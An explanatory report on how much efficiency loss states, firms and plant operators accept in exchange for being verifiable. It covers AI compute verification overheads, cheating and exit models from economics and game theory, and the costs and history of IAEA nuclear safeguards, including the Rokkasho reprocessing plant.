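# How much efficiency loss actors accept for verifiability in high-stakes technologies

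## What counts as the cost of being verifiable, and how is it measured?

Verification means that someone other than the actor checks whether the actor keeps a rule or tells the truth about what it did. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear plants, auditors check company accounts, and researchers are working out how to check the computing behind artificial intelligence (AI). The state, firm or plant operator being checked gives something up so that the check can happen. The overhead is that loss as a share of a stated base.

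The overhead of verifiability can vary widely, even within AI. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that running a language model in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read reduces throughput (useful work per unit of time) by about 1 to 3%. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that producing a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that keeps the private inputs hidden, for one step of fine-tuning a model takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Judging whether an operator would accept either overhead also requires knowing what the figure is measured against, what it omits, and how operators behaved when they faced that overhead.

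### Who checks whom, and who pays

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a "prover" is a company or government that wants to convince a verifier that its claim is true. The verifier may be a regulator, a rival state, a customer, or an agency acting for any of them.

Most of the burden falls on the party being checked because it holds the evidence. It owns the machines and keeps the records, so it has to install the meters, free up staff to answer questions and sometimes run its work more slowly. Cryptographic proofs are an extreme case. With *VeriLoRA* (2025), the system behind the thousandfold figure, the prover takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, while the verifier checks the result in under four seconds.

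Some parties accept checks because the law requires them. Others want something that the verifier will give only if convinced: a licence, a contract, investment, or matching restraint from a rival. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether it can be verified. A state that wants to check its rivals will usually have to let them check it in return.

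The prover and verifier can also share the cost. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes repeating recorded AI computations on trusted computers that both sides supply. For ordinary regulation, the OECD's guidance on assessing compliance costs (2014) separates what firms spend on compliance from what governments spend on administration and enforcement. It treats a regulatory fee as a transfer, because the fee moves part of the government's cost onto the firm. Adding the fee to the government's own spending would count the same money twice, but the fee still belongs in the firm's overhead.

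### Five kinds of cost

Financial costs are the easiest to count. The OECD guidance lists the time a firm takes to understand a new rule, along with staff, overheads, equipment, materials and outside services. Only expenses added by verification count, so meters that a factory would have bought anyway to manage its own stock are excluded.

When verification reduces how much equipment produces, the lost output is an opportunity cost, which is what the same resources would have earned in their best alternative use. This loss doesn't appear on an invoice. If engineers spend a month preparing for inspectors when they would otherwise have built something worth more than their pay, the difference is also an opportunity cost, on top of their wages.

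Delay is separate from lost output, although people often confuse the two. A factory can produce at its full rate while every batch sits in a warehouse waiting for release. Similarly, an AI company could buy enough extra machines to maintain its hourly output of proven answers, but each customer would still wait for the proof. Whether delay does harm depends on the use, since a bank's annual accounts can wait some weeks but a chat reply cannot.

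Being verifiable can also expose secrets. An inspector who can confirm that a plant makes only what it declares may also learn how the plant makes it. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief, describes the task as enabling one party to attest to another's actions without compromising the AI system's security or proprietary information. It is hard to put a monetary value on exposure because it is a risk rather than an expense, and the damage may come years later or never. Actors can also reduce exposure by accepting other burdens. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, protects the prover's secrets but takes the prover computing time to generate.

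The last kind of cost is lost freedom to change methods. A check is usually designed for one way of working, so the checked party has to keep working that way or renegotiate. In the tests by Asad and Grunseid, the protected mode disabled the usual tools for profiling code on the chip and restricted fine-grained timers, because both could leak protected data. It also blocked a function for sending the same data to many chips at once. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured work on models converted to integer or fixed-point numbers, so a developer has to use a number format that suits the proof. Lost freedom may matter little in a slow-moving industry, but it could plausibly outweigh a few percent of throughput where methods change every few months, though nobody seems to have measured it.

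### One-off and running costs, average and marginal costs

Some costs of verifiability come once and others recur with each proof. Xia and colleagues report the two separately. When they ran the proving system DeepProve on a small language model, set-up took 295 to 460 seconds, and the proof for a short input of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 270 seconds. An operator who wants a single proof therefore spends more time on set-up than on proving, but over ten thousand proofs, set-up averages less than 0.05 seconds per proof.

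The average cost of verification is its total cost divided by the checked party's output, and the marginal cost is what it adds to the cost of one more unit. Asad and Grunseid found both kinds of cost in the same machine. Each command that the host computer sends to the AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode, however many users' requests the command serves, so the overhead per request falls as the operator groups more requests together. Encrypting the traffic between chips adds roughly the same overhead for every byte, and grouping requests does not reduce it.

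An operator who has already paid for set-up will consider the marginal cost when deciding whether to run another job, while someone deciding whether to enter the business will consider the average cost, including set-up. Fixed costs weigh most on firms with little output to spread them over, and the OECD's *Regulating in a fast changing and complex world* links the fixed costs of growing regulation to a disproportionate burden on new and small firms. A check that is a minor expense for a large AI company could therefore keep a small one out of the market.

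### A percentage of what?

A hypothetical data centre costs $1 billion to build, lasts five years and earns $500 million a year, of which $100 million is profit. A verification rule requires monitoring equipment that costs 1% of the capital cost, and the monitoring slows the work by 3%. In this example, the owner can sell everything the centre produces, and running costs stay the same when output drops.

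| Cost | As stated | In dollars | Per year, over five years | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring equipment | 1% of capital cost | $10 million, once | $2 million | 0.4% |
| Slower work | 3% of throughput | $15 million every year | $15 million | 3% |

The slowdown costs $75 million over the centre's five-year life, before any discounting of later years, and the equipment costs $10 million. The slowdown is therefore seven and a half times as expensive, although its percentage is only three times as large. The two percentages can't be added to give a 4% overhead, because they are shares of different things. In dollars, the two costs together average $17 million a year, which is 3.4% of revenue and 17% of profit. Both figures are correct, but an opponent of the rule would quote the share of profit and a supporter the share of revenue.

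The dollar cost of the slowdown also depends on the market. If the centre has idle machines, a 3% loss of speed costs almost nothing. If the owner can buy replacement capacity at the original construction price, making up the loss costs about $31 million, plus power and staff.

The thousandfold figure for proofs has the same problem. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a model with 7 billion parameters, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it without a proof, depending on the length of the input. Yet their proofs took 38 to 253 seconds, about the same range as in the original paper. Most of the gap comes from the base, which is the time an unproven step takes. Xia and colleagues' figures imply a base of roughly 8 to 23 milliseconds, whereas the original proving times and a multiple of a thousand imply more than 100 milliseconds. The multiple also depends on whether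 it is calculated for a single step or for the whole run. If proving a step takes a thousand times as much computation as running it, an operator who proved only one step in every thousand would double the computation for the whole run.

A good measurement also keeps all other conditions the same. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and then off. One of their early, uncontrolled runs showed a 16% loss on a workload where the real loss was 2%, because leftovers from a previous test were slowing the chip. Their controlled measurement is still incomplete because it leaves out start-up time and attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed statement of what software it is running for a verifier to check.

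Measured costs like these are stronger evidence than estimates made before a rule takes effect, and those estimates are stronger evidence than opinions about what people will accept. One such opinion, from the same paper, is that most operators would give up confidentiality if it halved their throughput. That may well be true, but benchmarking chips cannot test it.

### Three limits of the evidence

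When a firm pays for a check because the law requires it, the firm has not freely accepted the cost. Its payment shows that complying was cheaper than the penalty or leaving the business, so the cost is at most what the firm would have lost by quitting. The payment does not show whether the firm would keep paying if the law no longer required it.

Survivorship is harder to correct for. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) challenged scholars who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. They compare the observation to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more in the district that cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra that rehearsed less may have picked easier music. Because states also pick their treaties, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom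 focus on a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Good compliance with shallow treaties is little evidence of how states would treat a demanding one.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) tests the idea on a commitment that members of the International Monetary Fund can make to leave current international payments unrestricted. In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, states that had made the commitment restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for other states. But among states that later signed, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before signature. Once von Stein controlled for the conditions that led states to sign, the commitment itself seemed to do little to constrain them.

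*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) disputes the result. It argues that a treaty can select willing states and also hold them to their commitments, and that von Stein's estimator rests on strong statistical assumptions. But it accepts that selection bias is a real problem, which is the point that matters for studying overhead. If states refused a regime because it cost too much, there is no record of compliance or spending to study. The regimes that survive show that particular parties accepted at least a certain cost in their own circumstances, and assuming that any party would accept the same cost overstates tolerance.

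Finally, the people who supply cost figures often have a stake in them. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) quotes the US budget office's 1998 observation that industry representatives call official estimates of regulatory cost too low, while public interest groups and federal agencies call them too high. The paper also compares forecasts with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, and finds that the forecast of total cost was too high for 12 and too low for 6. This gives some support for discounting industry's complaints, but less than it appears, because the total was often low only because the rule had cut emissions by less than planned, so firms had paid less and the public had benefited less. Later evidence is also patchy. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton,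 2021) reviewed studies of 13 major US environmental rules and found that most cover how firms complied but give only some insight into the cost per unit of compliance.

In AI verification, too, some overhead measurements come from firms with an interest in a low figure. Asad and Grunseid work for one such firm, Confidential.ai, and the similar result they cite comes from another, the chip maker NVIDIA. A sceptic with the same hardware could at least repeat Asad and Grunseid's test.

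### Signs that actors tolerated a cost

Stated opinions are unreliable, so it helps to look at what actors did. The strongest evidence is adoption without a mandate. A firm that accepts a check it could lawfully have declined has judged the check worth its cost, although a dominant customer may have left it little choice. Continued membership is also evidence when members are free to leave, but it is weaker evidence when leaving would mean losing trade or security.

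Many rules apply only above a certain size, such as a number of employees or a quantity of material, and these thresholds allow a more exact test. If the burden is bearable, the number of actors should change smoothly across the threshold. A cluster just below it suggests threshold avoidance, where actors stay small or split up to escape the check. The growth they gave up gives a rough idea of how burdensome they expected verification to be.

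A low exit rate also suggests that actors accept the efficiency loss, provided that one compares it with the rate before the rule and accounts for actors who never joined. All these signs rely on conduct that outsiders can see, so outsiders can't use them to distinguish a party that accepts the loss from one that stays in the regime, files its reports and secretly breaks the rule.

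## When does the cost of verification make an actor cheat or leave?

An actor that finds its overhead too high can secretly break the rule (evasion) or openly leave the regime (defection). A small model shows when each option benefits the actor.

Let R be what the regime is worth to the actor each year before overhead, compared with leaving. It may consist of a licence, access to a market or the restraint of rivals, minus anything the actor could gain by breaking the rule openly once outside. Let c be the overhead. Complying beats leaving if

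R > c

Cheating brings in three more quantities. The gain from breaking the rule is b, the probability that the verifier detects the breach is p, and the penalty is F, which covers everything the actor loses on detection, from fines to lost trade. If a cheat also escapes the overhead, complying beats cheating if

b + c < pF

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, which is the average loss if the actor took the same gamble many times.

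Suppose an activity is worth 100 a year, so the amounts below are percentages of its annual value. Cheating gains the actor b = 8 plus the verification overhead it avoids. The chance of being caught is p = 0.3 and the penalty is F = 40, so the expected penalty is 12. The regime is worth R = 10 to the actor. With an overhead of 3, cheating gains 11, which is less than the expected penalty, so the actor complies. With an overhead of 5, cheating gains 13, so the actor cheats. Above 10, the overhead exceeds the value of the regime, and an actor that has ruled out cheating leaves.

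An actor willing to cheat has less reason to leave, because cheating avoids the overhead. Evasion is worth R + b − pF, or 6 in the example, at any overhead, so such an actor would remain a nominal member even at an overhead of 50.

### Does a cheat really escape the overhead?

That result depends on the assumption that cheating avoids the whole overhead, which is realistic for some rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar condition to data protection, where a firm complies if its controls cost less than the detection probability times the fine and other losses. The condition has no separate b because the firm's only gain from cheating is the money it saves on controls.

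A state with a secret weapons plant is in a different position. Inspectors still visit its declared plants, and it still pays for their meters and lost output. If a cheat escapes only a share s of the overhead, the actor complies when b + sc < pF. In the example:

| Share of overhead a cheat escapes | Actor complies | Actor evades | Actor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | c below 4 | c above 4 | never |
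| Half | c below 8 | c from 8 to 12 | c above 12 |
| None | c below 10 | never | c above 10 |

If cheating wouldn't let a member avoid any of the overhead of verification, that overhead doesn't directly affect the temptation to cheat and matters only for the decision to leave. A regime can therefore impose more overhead without encouraging cheating if members bear it up front, or if it falls on activity they can't hide.

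### How stricter checks can backfire

Stricter checking usually raises both p and c. If a cheat escapes the overhead, an extra check strengthens compliance only when the increase in the expected penalty exceeds the increase in overhead. With F at 40, each percentage point of detection is worth 0.4, so a check that costs more than that per point makes cheating more attractive. These hypothetical levels of checking keep b, F and R as before:

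| Checking | p | c | Gain from cheating (b + c) | Expected penalty (pF) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.20 | 1 | 9 | 8 | Evades |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 3 | 11 | 12 | Complies |
| Heavy | 0.35 | 7 | 15 | 14 | Evades |

The heavy regime fails because gaining the last five points of detection adds four points of overhead. Such diminishing returns are common. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives one reason. A rational cheat picks the route least likely to be detected, so p for the whole regime is roughly the p of its weakest check. Doubling the inspections at declared data centres adds overhead but barely changes p if the easiest way to cheat is to build an undeclared one.

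Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, describes advice from Viscusi and Zeckhauser that an agency without the money to enforce a standard fully should usually choose a laxer one. Their model has a lump-sum penalty, as the example here does, and Jones shows that the advice depends on how the penalty varies with the size of the breach. If the penalty F grew with the breach, an actor facing a high overhead might cheat a little instead of a lot, and a single threshold for c would no longer describe its choice.

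The cost of detecting cheating can end an agreement by making members leave, even when cheaters can't avoid paying it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause development of the most advanced AI. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances secretly and succeeds, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration rather than estimating them. Each country pays for monitoring in advance, whether or not it then cheats, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing.

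At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country about 0.86, which is 57% of that gain. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a secret programme needs to catch up with the frozen leader falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years. Monitoring therefore has to find the programme faster. By month 24 it would cost about 1.8, and both countries would rather race than accept that cost. In this example the agreement is sustainable until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the start.

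### Getting more deterrence from each check

If checks are expensive, a verifier can try to rely on the penalty instead. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats an offender as someone who compares the expected value of an offence with that of other uses of their time. Catching offenders takes police and courts, while a fine only transfers money. Becker argues that if offenders respond only to the expected penalty, pF, society loses least by making detection very rare and punishment very severe. In the worked example, cutting p to 0.1 and raising F to 120 leaves the expected penalty at 12. If the lighter checking also cut the overhead from 3 to 1, the actor's margin in favour of complying would grow from 1 to 3.

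Actors can also save money by checking only the reports that somebody has a reason to fake. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studies two parties, one of whom knows how a project turned out and has to pay for an audit to prove it to the other. Suppose a borrower owes 50. If the project earns 80, the borrower pays the 50 and nobody audits. If it earns 30, the borrower requests an audit, pays 5 for it and hands over, say, 20. The borrower with 80 can't profit by claiming to have 30, since the audit would expose the lie. Only bad results need checking, so auditing costs nothing in good years. Townsend also found that auditing at random can leave both parties better off than following a fixed rule. However, the audits in this model never make mistakes, and real inspectors can.

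Cryptographers have quantified how much efficiency a protocol loses when it detects more cheating. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010) considers parties who want to compute a joint result from private data and who will cheat if they think they can get away with it. These "covert adversaries" weigh the risk of being caught against the benefit of cheating, so a protocol needs only a large enough chance of exposing them. Aumann and Lindell call this chance the deterrence factor.

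In their protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation. The other party opens all but one to check that they are honest, then uses the last. Tampering with one copy succeeds only if that copy stays closed. Together with a similar safeguard on the inputs, three copies give a deterrence factor of 50% and ten give about 90%. By the same formula, 99% takes more than a hundred copies. Since the data the parties exchange grows with the number of copies, going from 90% to 99% adds about nine times as much communication as reaching 90% required.

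### Late detection and false alarms

In the basic condition, an actor that cheats keeps the gain even if it is detected. Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting a bank robber keep the money, and one version of their security definition ensures that a detected cheater learns nothing. In the worked example, if detection always comes early enough to cancel the gain, the actor complies when (1 − p)(b + c) < pF. The overhead at which it starts to cheat then rises from 4 to about 9, even though the penalty and the chance of detection stay the same. Faster detection can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't increase the number of cheaters detected.

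False alarms have the opposite effect because they punish honest actors. If an honest actor faces a 5% risk of a false accusation that would lower its payoff by 20, its expected payoff from complying falls by 1. When the overhead is 3, that eliminates the whole margin in favor of complying.

So far the verifier has followed a fixed plan, but real verifiers also respond to incentives. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and the US government commissioned studies of it for arms control in the 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspectors. Suppose a fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. If every passenger paid, checking would waste money and the inspectors would stop, and then passengers would stop paying. In the stable outcome, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare. Dodgers then lose as much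 in fines, on average, as they save in fares, and the fines just cover the cost of checking. In Munich in 1997, fines covered only about half of the inspectors' cost. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, so p was lowest for the people most inclined to cheat.

False alarms create the same instability in Avenhaus's arms-control game. If every state complied, inspections could produce only false alarms, so the inspector would prefer not to inspect, and states would again gain from cheating. Full compliance becomes stable if the inspector announces a strategy in advance and can't back out of it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this inspector leadership. It is a reason to fix inspection schedules by treaty rather than let them depend on each year's budget or politics.

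### Staying below the threshold

Where checks apply only above a certain size, an actor has a third response, threshold avoidance, which means shrinking to stay below that size. Suppose the overhead is 5, and the actor in the worked example could escape verification by giving up activity worth 3 a year while keeping the benefits of the regime. It would be left with 10 − 5 = 5 if it complied, 6 if it evaded, and 10 − 3 = 7 if it shrank. It therefore shrinks, which is legal and carries no risk of a penalty.

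Some Spanish firms keep their reported revenue low to avoid closer tax monitoring, much as some companies stay below audit thresholds. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found firms clustering just below that line. An earlier version of the study, *Firms' Responses to Tax Enforcement Strategies* (2013), estimated that the firm on the margin cut its reported revenue by up to 7.5%. Some of these firms may have evaded tax by hiding sales, while others really did stay small.

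### When rivals carry the same overhead

If two rivals each lose 5% of their throughput to verification, both produce less but their relative position doesn't change. If only one of them loses throughput, it falls behind. The burden of verification on a competitor therefore has an absolute part and a relative part, and can be written as c + r(c − c′), where c is the actor's own overhead, c′ is its rival's, and r is how much the actor cares about relative position. With both overheads at 5, the burden is 5 and the actor in the example stays. If the rival's overhead is only 1 and r is 2, the burden is 13 and the actor leaves.

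Reciprocity helps less against evasion. An actor that secretly escapes an overhead its rival still bears saves that overhead and also gets ahead of its rival. With r = 1 and an overhead of 3 on each side, escaping is worth 6 instead of 3. Cheating then gains 14 against an expected penalty of 12. Equal overhead therefore makes actors more willing to stay in the regime but also more tempted to cheat.

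Equal treatment is also hard to arrange. The same equipment takes a larger share of a small operator's revenue than of a large operator's, and inspections that expose military secrets may hurt one side more than the other. In Gan's model, a joint pause does not change either country's share of strategic control, but the country that gains least per unit of monitoring cost limits how much monitoring cost the agreement can impose. Doubling the cost for only one country would prevent the agreement, just as doubling it for both would. Even if two rivals have equal overheads, both may fall behind a third that never joined.

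R also depends on whether rivals comply. If R comes entirely from their restraint, and the actor thinks there is only a 60% chance that they are complying, a regime that would be worth 10 with certain compliance is worth 6. Verification that reassures members about each other can therefore raise R as well as c, which is the best argument against keeping checks as light as possible. R also depends on what happens after an actor leaves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state that leaves an AI agreement if its better chance of winning the race outweighs the added risk of catastrophe. In that model, the most stable agreement is the one that minimizes the head start a state gains by leaving first.

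### How well does this describe states?

Actors within a state can have different incentives. In the example, a laboratory might collect the gain of 8 while the country as a whole bears the penalty of 40. If the laboratory's own share of the penalty is 10, its expected penalty is only 3, so it cheats even though its government would rather comply. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* avoids the problem by assuming the worst case, in which a government colludes with all its domestic companies. That assumption is sensible for designing checks, but it predicts behaviour poorly because a government that wants compliance can punish its own laboratories, and one that wants to cheat has to trust many engineers to keep quiet.

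Penalties between great powers are also weak, since no court can fine them. If F is 20 instead of 40, the expected penalty falls to 6 and the actor cheats even with no overhead. At an overhead of 3, the verifier would need a detection probability above 55% to deter it. In Gan's model, the only penalty is that the other country starts racing again, but a 32% chance of detection is still enough to deter cheating because cooperation is worth much more than the race. The threat works only if the cheated country would carry it out. Here it would, since racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6.

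*A System Overview* warns that deterrence weakens if a state can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction, but that an agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. If such excuses work half the time, a detection probability of 0.3 is effectively 0.15. Third parties also need proof they can check for themselves before they impose penalties. In the original covert model, the honest party detects the cheating but can't prove it to anyone else, which *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) identifies as a drawback. A later version of the model lets the honest party produce proof that others can check.

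Finally, people may discount a small chance of detection. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction deters more than the severity of punishment, and cites studies of seven felonies across US states that usually found the same. Becker explains this by arguing that offenders like risk. If leaders behave similarly, rare checks backed by huge penalties will deter less than the product pF implies. In the worked example, an actor that treats a 30% risk as 25% sees an expected penalty of 10 and cheats at an overhead of 3. Studies of these crimes are weak evidence about heads of government, but a verifier who fears a reckless rival will want more detection than the formula requires, and may not be able to afford it. At the start of Gan's pause, the most monitoring that either country would pay for gives about a 49% chance of detecting a secret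 advance in time. Raising that to 90% would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

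## What have states and plant operators paid for nuclear safeguards?

Foreign inspectors have been visiting nuclear plants since the 1960s, so nuclear safeguards provide a long record of how much checking states and operators will accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends the inspectors, publishes what it spends. Operators' costs are harder to isolate, because a plant that handles uranium or plutonium would measure and guard it even without inspections.

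Most states accept safeguards under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement that covers all its nuclear material. In return, they are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

### What safeguards require of a plant

Safeguards begin before a plant opens. The state sends the agency the plant's design, and inspectors compare the drawings with the building to learn where nuclear material will flow and to check for pipes or rooms that the drawings leave out.

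The operator then keeps accounts of its nuclear material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. According to the books, it holds 510 kg. If a stock-take finds 508 kg, the other 2 kg are "material unaccounted for". The gap could be due to measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft, and inspectors have to judge which is likely.

Because the accounts depend on the operator's measurements, inspectors weigh containers themselves, take samples and test the operator's instruments. Seals and cameras reduce this work. If inspectors have measured a container and its seal is still intact a year later, they don't need to measure it again.

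How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly someone could turn the nuclear material into a weapon. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) says it aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month.

The agency's model agreement of 1972 splits the bill. Each side pays for its own duties, and the agency pays for any extra measurements or samples that its inspectors request. It refunds an operator's unusual expenses only if it agreed to do so in advance. In practice the costs fall roughly as follows:

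| Step | Operator or state pays for | Agency pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Design declaration | Preparing documents, changing the design if necessary | Examining the documents and the building |
| Material accounting | Records, stock-takes, reports | Auditing the records |
| Measurement | The plant's own instruments and analyses | Independent instruments, samples and analyses |
| Seals and cameras | Space, power and access | Buying, servicing and checking them |
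| Inspection | Escorts, staff time, any lost output | Inspectors and travel |

Some of what operators spend on safeguards isn't an added cost, because the plant would have paid for it anyway. In *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, Ehinger and Johnson (2009) describe the IAEA's first inspection of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York in 1969. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the uranium and plutonium. West Valley was a commercial plant and guaranteed how much of this material its customers would get back, so the customers sent agents to witness measurements and sometimes analyse samples independently. The IAEA modelled its inspections on these checks, and much of the accounting it relied on already existed because customers wanted it.

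### What the agency spends

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €436.1 million is for operations. Nuclear verification receives €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating budget.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its inspectors had spent over 14,000 days in the field the year before, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals verified. Dividing the 2026 verification budget by these numbers gives rough averages, since the years don't match exactly:

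| Verification budget divided by | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 1,300 facilities and other locations | €132,000 each per year |
| 3,000 field verifications | €57,000 each |
| 14,000 inspector days in the field | €12,000 per day |

The verification budget is tiny compared with the value of nuclear electricity. AllMind AI, an automated news service, summarises an IAEA report as counting 416 power reactors with a capacity of about 376 gigawatts. If they run 80% of the time, they generate about 2,600 terawatt-hours a year, worth about €130 billion at an assumed wholesale price of €50 per megawatt-hour. The verification budget is about 0.13% of that value, or 7 cents per megawatt-hour.

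This figure covers only the agency's spending from governments' membership dues. It excludes voluntary contributions, which fund some of the agency's work, and spending by operators and national authorities. Even if operators and national authorities together spent ten times as much as the agency, the total would be only about 1.4% of the value of the electricity. Safeguards are therefore unlikely to determine whether an ordinary power reactor makes money.

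Costs differ widely between plants, which the averages don't show. *IAEA's Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards (2025)* describes how the agency identifies each route by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and estimates how long it would take. The agency does more checks on routes that would take two years or less, or that involve separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. After it revised this procedure, almost all the states concerned could expect no more field visits than before. The agency therefore shifts money from plants where cheating would be slow to those where a state could build a bomb quickly.

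### Are flat budgets real cuts?

The agency proposed a budget for 2026 and 2027 that would rise with prices. Its members instead agreed on zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget at the same number of euros as in 2025. The difference is 3.8% a year, or €51 million over the two years. If prices rise at that rate, the 2027 budget will buy about 7% less than the 2025 budget did.

The European Union, in *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), complained that repeated flat budgets "entail real cuts", and said that safeguards will probably need more money as the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities they cover grow. The agency also submitted about 11% more samples for laboratory analysis in 2022–2023 than in 2020–2021. The European Union still supported the flat budget for the sake of consensus.

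Late payment makes the shortage worse. The United States and China together owe about 45% of the agency's annual budget, and *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) reports that both increasingly pay late. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon.

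Members turned down an increase of about €17 million for 2026, which would have been shared among 180 countries. Refusing such a small sum can't show that safeguards cost members more than they are worth to them. Governments may be holding down all their contributions to international bodies, or each may hope that others will pay. Still, a verifier can run short of money even when the parties it checks can easily bear their own overhead.

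### Rokkasho, the hardest case

In the 1980s Japan decided to build a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle 800 tonnes of heavy metal (the uranium and plutonium in used fuel) a year. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, call it the largest challenge the IAEA had faced. The agency's previous experience came from plants such as Tokai in Japan, which handled about 100 tonnes a year, and Karlsruhe in Germany, about 30.

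Plutonium is harder to account for at larger plants. Karlsruhe produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year, and at the same ratio of plutonium to spent fuel, Rokkasho would produce 8,000 kg. A measurement error of 1% would be 3 kg at Karlsruhe and 80 kg at Rokkasho. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so that error could hide less than half a bomb's worth at Karlsruhe and ten bombs' worth at Rokkasho. Larger reprocessing plants therefore need more precise measurement, which offsets some of the cost advantage that large operators usually have.

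Continuous operation also makes it harder to account for nuclear material. West Valley processed fuel in short campaigns, and inspectors can measure the material inside a plant when it empties its equipment between campaigns. Large modern plants run for most of the year. If a plant that operates 200 days a year had to stop for two extra days every month, it would lose 24 days, or 12% of its output.

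Near-real-time accountancy estimates the stock of nuclear material from frequent measurements while the plant keeps running. It protects throughput but requires more instruments, data links and software. Operators have a strong reason to accept that expense if they would otherwise have to stop the plant.

Inspectors also need measurements that the operator can't control. Ehinger and Johnson describe how inspectors at West Valley mostly watched the operator's instruments and wrote down the readings, so they could have missed a falsified instrument. At Karlsruhe, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so the accounts had missed very small amounts of undissolved fuel particles that might contain plutonium.

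From 1988 to 1992, a forum of more than 50 experts, funded largely by Japan, considered how to safeguard a plant of this size. They recommended using independent seals, cameras and other surveillance wherever possible, as well as near-real-time accountancy and an on-site laboratory. The laboratory would cut the cost of shipping samples and give inspectors results sooner. Japan and the agency now jointly run one at Rokkasho.

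Checking the tanks alone was cumbersome and slow, according to Johnson and Ehinger. The agency judged just under 100 vessels important for safeguards, and each had to be calibrated so that instrument readings would give the true volume of its contents. Inspectors used the operator's data for the least important vessels. For more important ones, they watched at least one calibration run and recorded their own readings, and for the most important, they fully inspected three runs. Teams often set up the equipment inside cells that the operator would later seal, so future calibrations have to use outside pipes that may differ from the original ones.

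### The cost of adding equipment late

The agency received preliminary designs for Rokkasho very early, which should have let it request changes while they were cheap. But the operator's contracts made changes very difficult, and the agency didn't yet know in detail what it would require.

The tank that receives dissolved fuel gives the first high-accuracy measurement in the plant. To study it, the Japanese built an exact copy at a demonstration site before installing the real one. Problems still appeared during commissioning, and the tank's interior needed slow, costly modifications.

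The data systems also caused trouble. The operator, the Japanese authorities and the IAEA each needed a system that could exchange data with the other two but remain independent. Johnson and Ehinger write that designing such systems after the plant is nearly complete is "a costly and frustrating experience". The IAEA started its own system much too late, so the operator had to change how it formatted and sent its declarations. Some measures the expert forum had recommended also proved more expensive and technically harder than its members had expected.

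These accounts describe the burden in terms of tanks, tests and rebuilt equipment, which can't be converted into a share of construction or operating cost. The 0.13% figure for electricity can't be used instead, because it averages a few plants like Rokkasho with hundreds of simpler ones.

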